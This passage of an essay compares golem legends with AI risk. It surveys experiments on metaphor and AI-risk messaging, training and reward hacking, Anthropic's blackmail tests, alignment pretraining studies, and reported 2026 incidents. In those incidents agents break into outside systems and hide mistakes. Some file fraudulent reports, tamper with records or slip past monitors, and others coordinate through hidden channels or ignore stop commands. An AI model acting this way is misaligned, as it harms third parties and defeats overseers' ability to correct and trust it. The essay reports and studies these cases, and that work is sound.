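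Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them most. Nearly everyone else cited the statistics, but both groups had read the same statistics, so those could not explain the difference. If the finding is right, a person who says a golem story had no effect on her opinion of AI may be mistaken.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that describing crime as a beast or virus affected which subjects people wanted to investigate further when the metaphor was in the report's first sentence, but not when it was in the last. They also had people think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without either metaphor, and that made no difference to their proposals. Apparently, having the word in mind was not enough, and people had to apply it to crime while they took in the facts.

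*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* reports a later series of experiments in which people ranked a list of measures. Among 939 readers, 42% of those given the beast metaphor ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 31% of those given the virus metaphor.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) failed to find the effect. They thought that the original report contained other metaphors that reinforced the first, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened", so they wrote a version without these. They also added a group that read only that crime was a problem. In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, neither metaphor made a difference. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, regardless of the wording. Only the fourth experiment was large enough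 to detect a small effect, which required at least 967 people.

*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, which follows up the original experiments, reports that people's understanding of one of the listed measures had changed since 2011. It also reanalyses another laboratory's data and finds that the metaphor had an effect after accounting for people's existing attitudes to crime. That may be correct, but an effect that depends so much on how researchers sort and adjust the answers is probably small and may not carry over to other subjects.

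In the beast experiments, people who imagined a real beast in the city wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. The Prague golem is stopped by taking the name out of its mouth, so people who read its story might favour an off switch for AI over inspections, slower development or better training. Wolpe and Rosen do favour an off switch, but only an experiment could show whether the story can lead people to that view.

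### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out other harms

Some critics accept that frightening stories about AI may be partly true but object that they draw attention away from harms it already causes. One scholar interviewed by Chubb and colleagues said that thought experiments about superintelligence can paint "some very vivid pictures", which makes the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

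Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

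The headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people care less about present harms. In the first experiment, readers of these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the third, larger experiment. In every condition of that experiment, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them.

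Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a limited amount of worry and that catastrophe uses it up. It tells us less about governments, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers highly, whereas a regulator with one budget has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, similarly accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the question still open for funding, expertise and institutional agendas. To study that, researchers would have to examine budgets and legislation, which headline experiments can't measure.

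People who campaign on AI have a different complaint about extinction stories: they do not get anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how fast things can grow, and find nothing in such warnings that relates to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, to jobs, relationships and mental health. They want to mobilise the public, so they focus on which messages raise concern. For judging the golem, it is just as important to ask whether a story gives people a false idea of the danger, which it can do even if it raises concern.

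### Stories about the reader's own life

The golem story of a rabbi in sixteenth-century Prague is a warning far removed from a modern reader's life. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports two experiments with stories much closer to participants' own lives, though neither was about AI risk. An AI system asked people about their circumstances, then started a story in which a public problem had reached them personally. Participants continued the story and could accept or ignore phrases the system offered. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the problem was cuts to science funding, and participants wrote about having to wait fourteen months for a specialist because too few had been trained. In the other, with 894 people, an attack on satellites disrupted their daily lives.

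The researchers compared these people with others who had read a ready-made story on the same topic. Writing about their own lives made the problem feel closer, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A shift of 0.36 would put the average member of the writing group above about 64% of the comparison group.

Opinions about policy changed less predictably. Compared with the ready-made story, the personal one raised support by 0.54 standard deviations for protecting satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. In the science experiment, it did not raise support significantly more than using the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The ready-made story in that experiment was about a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer, so one group read about a success of science while the other wrote about a failure to fund it.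 The difference between these groups therefore cannot be attributed to the personal details alone.

People who knew little about an issue generally changed their opinions more. In the science experiment, the personal story had almost no effect on the policy opinions of people who already knew the subject fairly well. If the same holds for AI, the golem myth would most affect newcomers, who are also least able to tell where the comparison fails.

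Feeling close to a danger is useful if the danger is real. The As-If Machine could presumably also make a false danger feel close, for instance by having someone write about her vacuum cleaner plotting against her. Vividness helps explain why a golem story might influence people, but it is not evidence that they end up better informed.

### The stories people already know

The greatest limitation of all the experiments described here is that experimenters cannot remove the influence of stories participants have known since childhood. If most people in every group have seen *The Terminator*, comparing the groups shows only the effect of one more text. Finding no difference might mean that stories have little influence, or that they had already shaped participants' expectations before the experiment began.

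Surveys can cover a longer period, but they do not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues questioned different people each month, so they could see that the popular metaphors had changed but not whether any individual's had. They recommend following the same people over time. Researchers could also start with children and record what they watch and read, or compare countries with different stories, but countries differ in many other ways, including how much people use AI.

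People's expectations of AI can also come from using it. In Hou and colleagues' study, 89% of participants had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. They were online workers rather than a cross-section of the country, but it is becoming hard to find adults whose ideas about AI come mostly from stories. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows that it has no body and can talk, whatever she has heard about golems. She is less likely to have learned from it whether a much more capable system would let people switch it off, so if stories still shape expectations, they probably do so on questions like that.

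The golem is easier to study than the Terminator in one way, because many adults have probably never heard the story. Researchers could find people who would be reading it for the first time, though they would already know similar stories, such as the sorcerer's apprentice from the Disney film.

### How to test the golem

A simple experiment could randomly assign readers to one of three texts of equal length. The first would tell the story of the rabbi's flooded kitchen and explain that an AI system can go wrong in the same way. The second would explain the same problem without the golem, perhaps using an AI agent that is told to order supplies and keeps ordering after the storeroom is full. The third would cover an unrelated topic, such as the bridges of Prague. Without the second group, researchers might credit the golem story with what any clear explanation would have taught.

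The questions should include statements that are true, statements that are false, and some that nobody can yet answer.

| Statement for readers to judge | Answer | What the kitchen story might do |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system can do harm by carrying out its instructions exactly | True | Increase agreement |
| An AI system has to turn against people before it can harm them | False | Reduce agreement |
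| AI systems usually have bodies | False | Increase agreement |
| Each AI system obeys one person | False | Increase agreement |
| People will always be able to stop an AI system in time | Unknown | Make readers too confident, because the rabbi stops the golem at once |

The false statements are essential because a story might make people agree with every alarming sentence they read, and researchers who asked only about real dangers would mistake this for learning. Researchers would not score the question whose answer is unknown, but would check whether readers became more certain than the evidence allows, in either direction.

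The study would benefit from a fourth group that reads the Prague legend, in which the golem goes on a rampage. Those readers might conclude that AI has to become violent to be dangerous, which is the mistake the kitchen story could correct.

Earlier studies offer some lessons for the experiment's design. Half the readers should get one set of questions first and half the other, so that a difference in difficulty isn't mistaken for a change of mind, as may have happened in Hou and colleagues' results on loss of control. The experiment would need at least a thousand people to detect a small effect, and probably more with four groups. Researchers should repeat the questions after a month, since the best argument for the story is that people will remember it. They should wait until the end to ask whether people had already heard of golems, so that the question doesn't bring the subject up too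 early.

Questionnaires about future technologies have a further weakness. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) defends experiments on technologies that do not exist yet, but warns that people are poor at predicting how they will feel and behave, even in situations they know well. It recommends putting participants into realistic simulations where possible. Part of the golem experiment would be easy to simulate, because AI agents already exist. After the reading, each participant could give a simulated agent a household or office task. A reader who had understood the kitchen story should tell the agent when to stop, and should check on it before it finishes.

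If readers of the kitchen story wrote better instructions than readers of the plain explanation, and were no more likely to believe the false statements, those who favour the comparison would have the evidence they now lack. It would also support the comparison if both groups did equally well on the day but only the story's readers still remembered to set a limit a month later. If the story's readers wrote no better instructions and more of them expected AI to have a body and a single master, the critics would be right about this story, though other stories might have different effects. Nobody can yet simulate with confidence whether people could stop a far more capable system, so on that question researchers could measure only what readers believe and how sure they are.

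## Training in place of commands, and what models learn from stories about AI

The rabbi's wife tells the kitchen golem to pour water into the barrel, and that order is its only aim. Users give orders to language models too, but developers have already trained the models by then, and most of the models' habits come from that training. Someone who reasons from the golem story will look for the mistake in the wording of the order, when it may lie in the training.

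### How a model gets its goals

A language model begins as billions of random numbers that turn a piece of text into a guess about what comes next. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer works through an enormous collection of text. It compares the model's guess at each next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to make the real one slightly more likely. After "The golem picked up the bucket and fetched the", for example, the adjustment might make "water" more likely. Repeating this billions of times teaches the model grammar and facts, and also how nurses, lawyers and con men talk, because knowing who is speaking makes the next word easier to predict.

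A model that has only been pretrained can continue a con man's letter as readily as a nurse's notes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) uses "persona" to mean the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's writings. It builds on the theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas, and that later training assembles an assistant from pieces of them. Some of those pieces probably come from fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

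In the second stage, developers train the model on example conversations in which an assistant answers well, but the same examples can fit more than one goal. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where a model assigns trading runs to crews. They first trained one copy of the model on documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on documents about clerks who keep costs down. Both copies then got the same kind of examples, in which the crew required by the charter was always also the cheapest. In tests where the two differed, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

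The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The copy trained on the charter now followed it just 13% of the time. In this simple setting, at least, a few contrary examples could undo much of the effect of training on the charter.

Models can also learn much more from examples than the subject the examples cover. Jan Betley and his colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and one of the models then wrote that AI should enslave humans (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding".

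The third stage uses feedback. The model produces answers, people or software score them, and training makes whatever scored well more common. A model can therefore learn to please the people or satisfy the software that scores it. According to *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critic's forum post, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the model became so flattering that the company had to withdraw an update.

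### A program that passes its tests

Suppose developers ask a model to write a program that calculates the postage for any parcel. Three tests check it on parcels of 1, 2 and 5 kilograms. The model gets one point if all three answers are right and nothing otherwise. It can write a real calculator, which passes about 70% of the time because the model sometimes makes a mistake. Or it can look at the tests and write a program that contains only those three answers. That program passes every time but is useless for parcels of any other weight.

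If the model takes the shortcut on a share *p* of its attempts, its average score is:

0.7 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 0.7 + 0.3*p*

The average rises with *p*, so once the model has found the shortcut, training pushes it to take the shortcut more often. The formula does not include what the user wanted. The model may still be able to answer correctly, if asked, that the user would not be happy with a program that works for only three parcels, but the scoring gives it no reason to act on that knowledge.

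Real models do much the same. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports tests in which models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task. METR does not attribute this to misunderstanding, because the models showed that they knew users would not want it and disavowed cheating when asked.

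In a later experiment, OpenAI separated what a company wants from what its training rewards. Researchers trained a model on documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. In the version from late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded.

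### What is left of the literal servant

Unlike the kitchen golem, a model that takes the postage shortcut may have correctly identified the task's purpose, so careful wording helps less than Wiener's tales of literal-minded magic suggest. Even if the user adds "make sure it works for every parcel", a model with a strong enough tendency to take the shortcut might still take it.

The specification problem remains, as a gap between what developers want and what they measure. The developer who wrote only three tests made the same kind of mistake as the rabbi's wife, but before the user typed anything. The remedy also differs. Developers can test the program on parcels the model has not seen, or have someone read the code.

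A model's ability to speak is less reassuring than it seems. Rabbi Zeira found out what Rava's man was by talking to him. Baines and colleagues also questioned their models in conversation. One copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13% of the time, but both endorsed it about equally, so anyone who relied on an interview would have trusted both.

The meaning a model attaches to its behaviour may also affect what it does next. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that models that learned to cheat on tasks later misbehaved more widely when acting as agents, even after standard safety training had made them behave well in chats. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad. If a few documents can have this effect, stories about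 AI might also influence how models behave.

### Why Claude chose blackmail

The best-known evidence for that idea comes from a test in which AI models blackmailed people. In one version, a model handles an organisation's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Models often threatened to expose him. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the original 2025 study, says the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that models preferred ethical options when they had them. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary of the follow-up research, puts the blackmail rate at up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Because the scenario was built to provoke blackmail, that figure doesn't describe the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

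Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, considered three explanations:

1. Safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
2. Other training, such as training to improve the model's abilities, had spread bad habits.
3. Safety training had left a gap, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text.

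They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the test the model used tools on its own. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to the character called Claude.

The researchers also found that further reinforcement learning (training on scores) reduced the misbehaviour. This is good evidence against the first explanation but weak evidence against the second, because they chose exercises that teach harmlessness. Those runs could not show whether other kinds of training had done damage.

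They then tried several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Test | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations | Average of three scenarios | 22% | 15% |
| Similar transcripts in which the assistant also reasons about its values | Average of three scenarios | 22% | About 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | Average of three scenarios | 22% | About 1% |
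| Documents about Claude's constitution, with stories of well-behaved AI | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

Examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, although they closely resembled the test. Examples that included reasons helped far more. The training on advice used much less text and looked nothing like the test, because the user faced the dilemma rather than the model. Its success is therefore better evidence that the model had learned something general.

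In Claude's constitution, Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. The stories, which other models wrote, show AI characters acting in line with it. The researchers report that a small set of stories reduced misbehaviour significantly even without the other documents. Adding about 12,000 stories to a mixture of documents reduced misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. None of these stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The stories emphasised good "mental health", such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but the researchers don't know whether that mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

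### What the new training does not prove

These are measured effects of new training. The cause of the original blackmail is a separate question. In a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic said it believes the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) made this sound even simpler, writing that "Claude did what the stories said it would do."

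On 3 October 2026 the website Silicon Canals corrected an article that had treated science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail. The corrected version says that Anthropic's experiments did not isolate science fiction as the cause or rule out other explanations. It also qualifies the company's report that newer Claude models never blackmail anyone in this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in fewer than 1% of cases, and the pretraining data for later models may have included descriptions of the test.

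The correction is right, because a remedy can work even when its absence didn't cause the problem, as aspirin does for headaches. Training on advice about ethical dilemmas also worked very well, but nobody concludes that Claude blackmailed people because the internet had too little such advice.

The forum post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers two other explanations that fit the results. ("Hyperstition" here means that writing about misaligned AI helps bring it about.) Claude may have drawn on the many stories in which one human blackmails another, and put itself in the place of a disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, many good examples could have overwhelmed the original cause. The scenario may also have contributed, since an affair revealed in the emails just before a shutdown looks like a plot device.

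A commenter on the post defended Anthropic, arguing that the success of the stories shows that pretraining text influences behaviour even after standard safety training. I think this makes some role for pretraining likely, but it doesn't show that stories about AI matter more than the rest of the text. To isolate their effect, researchers would have to train two models on text that differs only in its material about AI.

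### Models that grew up on different stories

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came close to that experiment, though without the blackmail test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction passages.

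The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice between a good action and a bad one, such as making its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. They had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and left the other 1,503 out of the documents.

| Text about AI in training | Bad choices, questions used for the documents | Bad choices, other questions |
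|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about well-behaved AI made a large difference, even on questions that the documents did not cover. Text about misbehaving AI made a small difference on the questions the documents covered and none on the others. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% looks more like a slight change in how the model guesses than a shift toward bad behavior. The fall from 45% to 31% after filtering out ordinary text about AI is better evidence that such text does some harm.

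All four models went through the same later training on examples and preferences. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen extra good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had seen extra misbehaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But adding the bad examples only in the last 1% of the first stage raised bad choices to about 74%, measured before any later training.

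Tice and colleagues got far weaker results from fiction alone than from documents about specific dangerous choices. The fiction consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. They suggest that too much of a novel is scenery and plot, or that small models can't apply the lesson to high-stakes situations. Anthropic had success with stories, but it used larger models and stories that narrated the characters' reasoning, which may explain the difference.

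The experiment has other limits. The researchers trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than resisting temptation over a long task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated part of the study on a model about the size of its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, a second on as many about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies scored in the expected order, though with smaller gaps than in the original study. On most tests of chat behaviour, the first two copies did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

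OpenAI has no good explanation for these results. One possibility is that any discussion of how AI can go wrong, whether or not it ends happily, makes the issue more prominent to a model and helps it learn good behaviour from later training. If so, cautionary tales could even help.

Researchers also disagree about when such text must be added during training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it late in training. Minder and colleagues inserted short comments from a well-behaved assistant into about 10% of their training documents. The comments improved the model's choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas only if they were present from the start, but adding them late was enough to help the model resist users' attempts to get around its safety training.

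### Whether people should write fewer cautionary tales

*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025) sets out the worry that stories about dangerous AI could make AI dangerous. If they do, people who warn about dangerous AI may be causing the problem they fear, and retelling the golem legend as a parable about AI would add slightly to that problem. TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

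Some evidence for this comes from outside the pretraining studies. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that an early version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's earlier research, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. Anthropic had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour. But those transcripts described a Claude model in detail, and the golem legend gives a model much less to identify with. None of the studies described here tested what models learn from golem stories.

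A single story is also a tiny part of a training set. A golem tale of 1,500 words comes to roughly 2,000 tokens, or one part in 250 million of a 500-billion-token set. It would take about two and a half million such tales to match the 5 billion tokens of extra text that Tice and colleagues added to that set. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a similar point in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, calling its own writing "a drop in the ocean". This defends any one writer better than it defends all of them together, because small contributions add up. The group also argues that later training matters more than pretraining. It cites an experiment in which fake documents about Claude cheating made Claude cheat more, until later training largely removed the effect.

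Developers are in a much better position to act than writers. They can filter out stories about villainous AI, label them as bad examples, or add better ones. Filtering is imprecise. The list of terms that Tice and colleagues used removed about 9% of the pretraining text, and a filter for hostile non-human beings could easily remove stories about rampaging golems. It would also remove knowledge that a model might need to help with safety research. Adding good examples worked better in their study and required no filtering. Developers can also reward good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* and report improvements well beyond the areas they trained on.

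Turner added the notice "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations" to his post after Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people must be able to discuss openly how AI could go wrong. Turner still regards how much harm such discussion does as an empirical question. If the effect proves strong and most developers ignore it, public warnings will do some harm, though he guesses that the risk is worth talking about anyway.

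Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that it is hard to imagine a case in which the warnings were a mistake. He reasoned that the warnings did no damage unless ordinary human writing can make AI dangerous. In that case, developers need to know before they train on it, and they can only learn it from people who talk about dangerous AI. Silence would have been better only if the warnings were the sole dangerous part of the text, and silence was no longer an option once *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out.

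Randall's argument shows why general silence is a poor safety measure. It doesn't show that every cautionary tale does more good than harm, since a developer could learn of the danger from one careful paper without a thousand films. The AI Futures Project adds that anyone who switches on a superintelligent machine while hoping that odd details in its training data won't determine its behaviour has already failed.

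## Recorded AI incidents compared with the tale

By late 2026, AI companies had published enough accounts of misbehaving agents for anyone to compare the golem story with real cases. The flooded kitchen is the best version to start from because it most resembles a badly specified task. The golem means no harm, cannot speak and stops as soon as the rabbi comes home. Someone who took this tale as a guide to AI would expect an agent to cause harm without malice, push a task past its purpose, act alone and deceive no one. They would also expect its maker to notice soon and be able to stop it.

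Other golem tales would suggest other predictions. In one, Rabbi Eliyahu could see his golem growing and still stopped it too late. Anyone who picks a version now knows what happened in 2026 and can choose one that fits, so a match is weak evidence that the tale has predictive value. A mismatch is more useful because it shows where someone who relied on the tale would have been unprepared.

### Reckless servants

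The predictions about malice and overdone tasks hold up fairly well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July and the fourth in September. All four began as exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

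| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Kept writing that its surroundings were simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into the systems of unrelated organisations | Decided that it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
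| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal beyond completing the exercise. It attributes their behaviour to recklessness, in that they would do harm to complete a narrow task, and to biased reasoning, in that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. As in the tale's kitchen episode, the problem was also partly a gap in the instructions, which never listed the systems a model could attack. When researchers reran parts of Opus 4.7's case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack,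 the model went ahead significantly less often.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain as that of a servant following a badly worded order. When researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model more readily admitted that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The kitchen golem pours water because the rabbi's wife told it to, not because it thinks the water isn't real.

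The closest match to the flooded kitchen is an OpenAI incident from July 2026. OpenAI's agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, got out of a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for days anyway, because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and the extra days did not raise their scores.

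Like the golem that keeps fetching water, the agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A person stuck on an impossible exercise would eventually tell the teacher. To encourage similar behaviour, OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

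Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* rejects the argument that the case matters less because the AI was only doing what OpenAI told it to do. The essay argues, citing the paperclip maximiser, that misalignment was always going to work like this, which is also the lesson of the kitchen tale.

One set of cases fits the prediction about malice less well. Journalist Emily Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes notes that a model left for its future self during training. In them, the model told itself to view its relationship with the user as one of equals and to "feel no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI counted 27 such cases, which one of its researchers called relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. The notes sound more like *R.U.R.* than any golem tale. But refusing to be a servant is different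 from wishing people harm, and Forlini does not report that the notes led to harm.

### Deception

In Anthropic's four incidents, the models never tried to hide what they had done, which fits the silent golem. But Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A model can also mislead its overseers without intending to. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated made its actions appear harmless.

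OpenAI's cases include plainer deception. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models by 16 October 2026. In one, a model left itself notes during training about concealing mistakes, including the advice to "be transparent only if asked". Another model invented figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. Shepparton News reports that investigators found models trying to hide misconduct by tampering with records of their actions. ABC News also reported in October on an OpenAI agent that falsely denied something it had done.

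Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. He was distinguishing it from cases where a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another, and that distinction still matters. A model that hides a mistake to get a better score is cheating, but it need not have a secret plan. However, the prediction that there would be no deception at all was wrong.

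Because the golem is silent, the tale is poor preparation for judging an AI agent's account of its own work. The rabbi's wife has no account from the golem to believe or doubt, and she can see the kitchen floor herself. People who supervise AI agents often have little evidence beyond the agents' own reports and records, so they need a way to check the work that doesn't depend on what the agents tell them.

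### Who noticed, and when

Victims and outside researchers sometimes noticed before the makers did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company traced the intrusion to its agents the next day. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent passing messages and accessing the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know the extent of this behavior.

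Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, and months passed before the company discovered or disclosed them. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which belongs to Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files. The Australian government heard about it only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). He also said that the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, SBS News, 2026).

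One of the 19 published cases looks very similar. In June an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical appears several times in the agent's written reasoning before the download. OpenAI does not name the website, so it is unclear whether it was the Australian one.

Anthropic was also slow to detect its fourth incident, which took place in January 2026 and came to light in August. In July, the company had searched about 141,000 records of test runs but missed a batch that included the January case. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Insurance Journal (2026), drawing on Reuters' reporting, describes signs that neither company was watching its agents while they misbehaved.

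The tale is most misleading about how easily damage is noticed. A flood in the rabbi's own kitchen is hard to miss, but an AI company runs huge numbers of agents at once, and they may do damage on somebody else's computers. Better monitoring could make such damage easier to notice. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had similar monitors in July but was not running them on these tests.

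### Whether the stop worked

OpenAI eventually shut down the tests and quarantined the research model, and its account does not describe any agent resisting this. In that respect the incident resembles the tale, in which the rabbi comes home and stops the golem.

Weaker measures worked less well. In early July, before OpenAI understood what the agents were doing, its engineers rebuilt a broken internal service and accidentally erased the place where the agents left messages. By 8 July the agents had built a new one. Lucian's pestle is a better comparison than the golem, since chopping it in two only produced two water carriers. But the engineers weren't trying to stop the agents, and they restarted the tests themselves, so this does not show that a deliberate shutdown would have failed.

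An order to stop can also fail in ordinary use. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes an AI safety director at Meta whose agent deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated commands to stop. The rabbi's wife had the same trouble with the golem, but she had only borrowed it, whereas the director was using her own agent.

Some agents stopped without an order, though not reliably. Anthropic's research model ended its attack after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran the case from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so the good outcome may have been luck. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task but couldn't, and the break-ins followed. A stop control that only people can use is of little help when the AI is the first to detect a problem.

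### More than one servant

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of Claude working alone, which fits the tale. OpenAI's agents worked together. OpenAI had meant to keep most of them apart, but they found a way to exchange messages, then divided up the work and shared discoveries. One agent hesitated because it recognised it had no permission to harm real systems. Another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Others refused to join in, and one wrote that the group's conduct was "clearly unethical".

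In the tales, golems do not take orders from other golems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this kind of influence between AI agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Every agent had to write a program, but one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its program give the wrong answer that the faulty test required, much like the postage program that contained only three answers.

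| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
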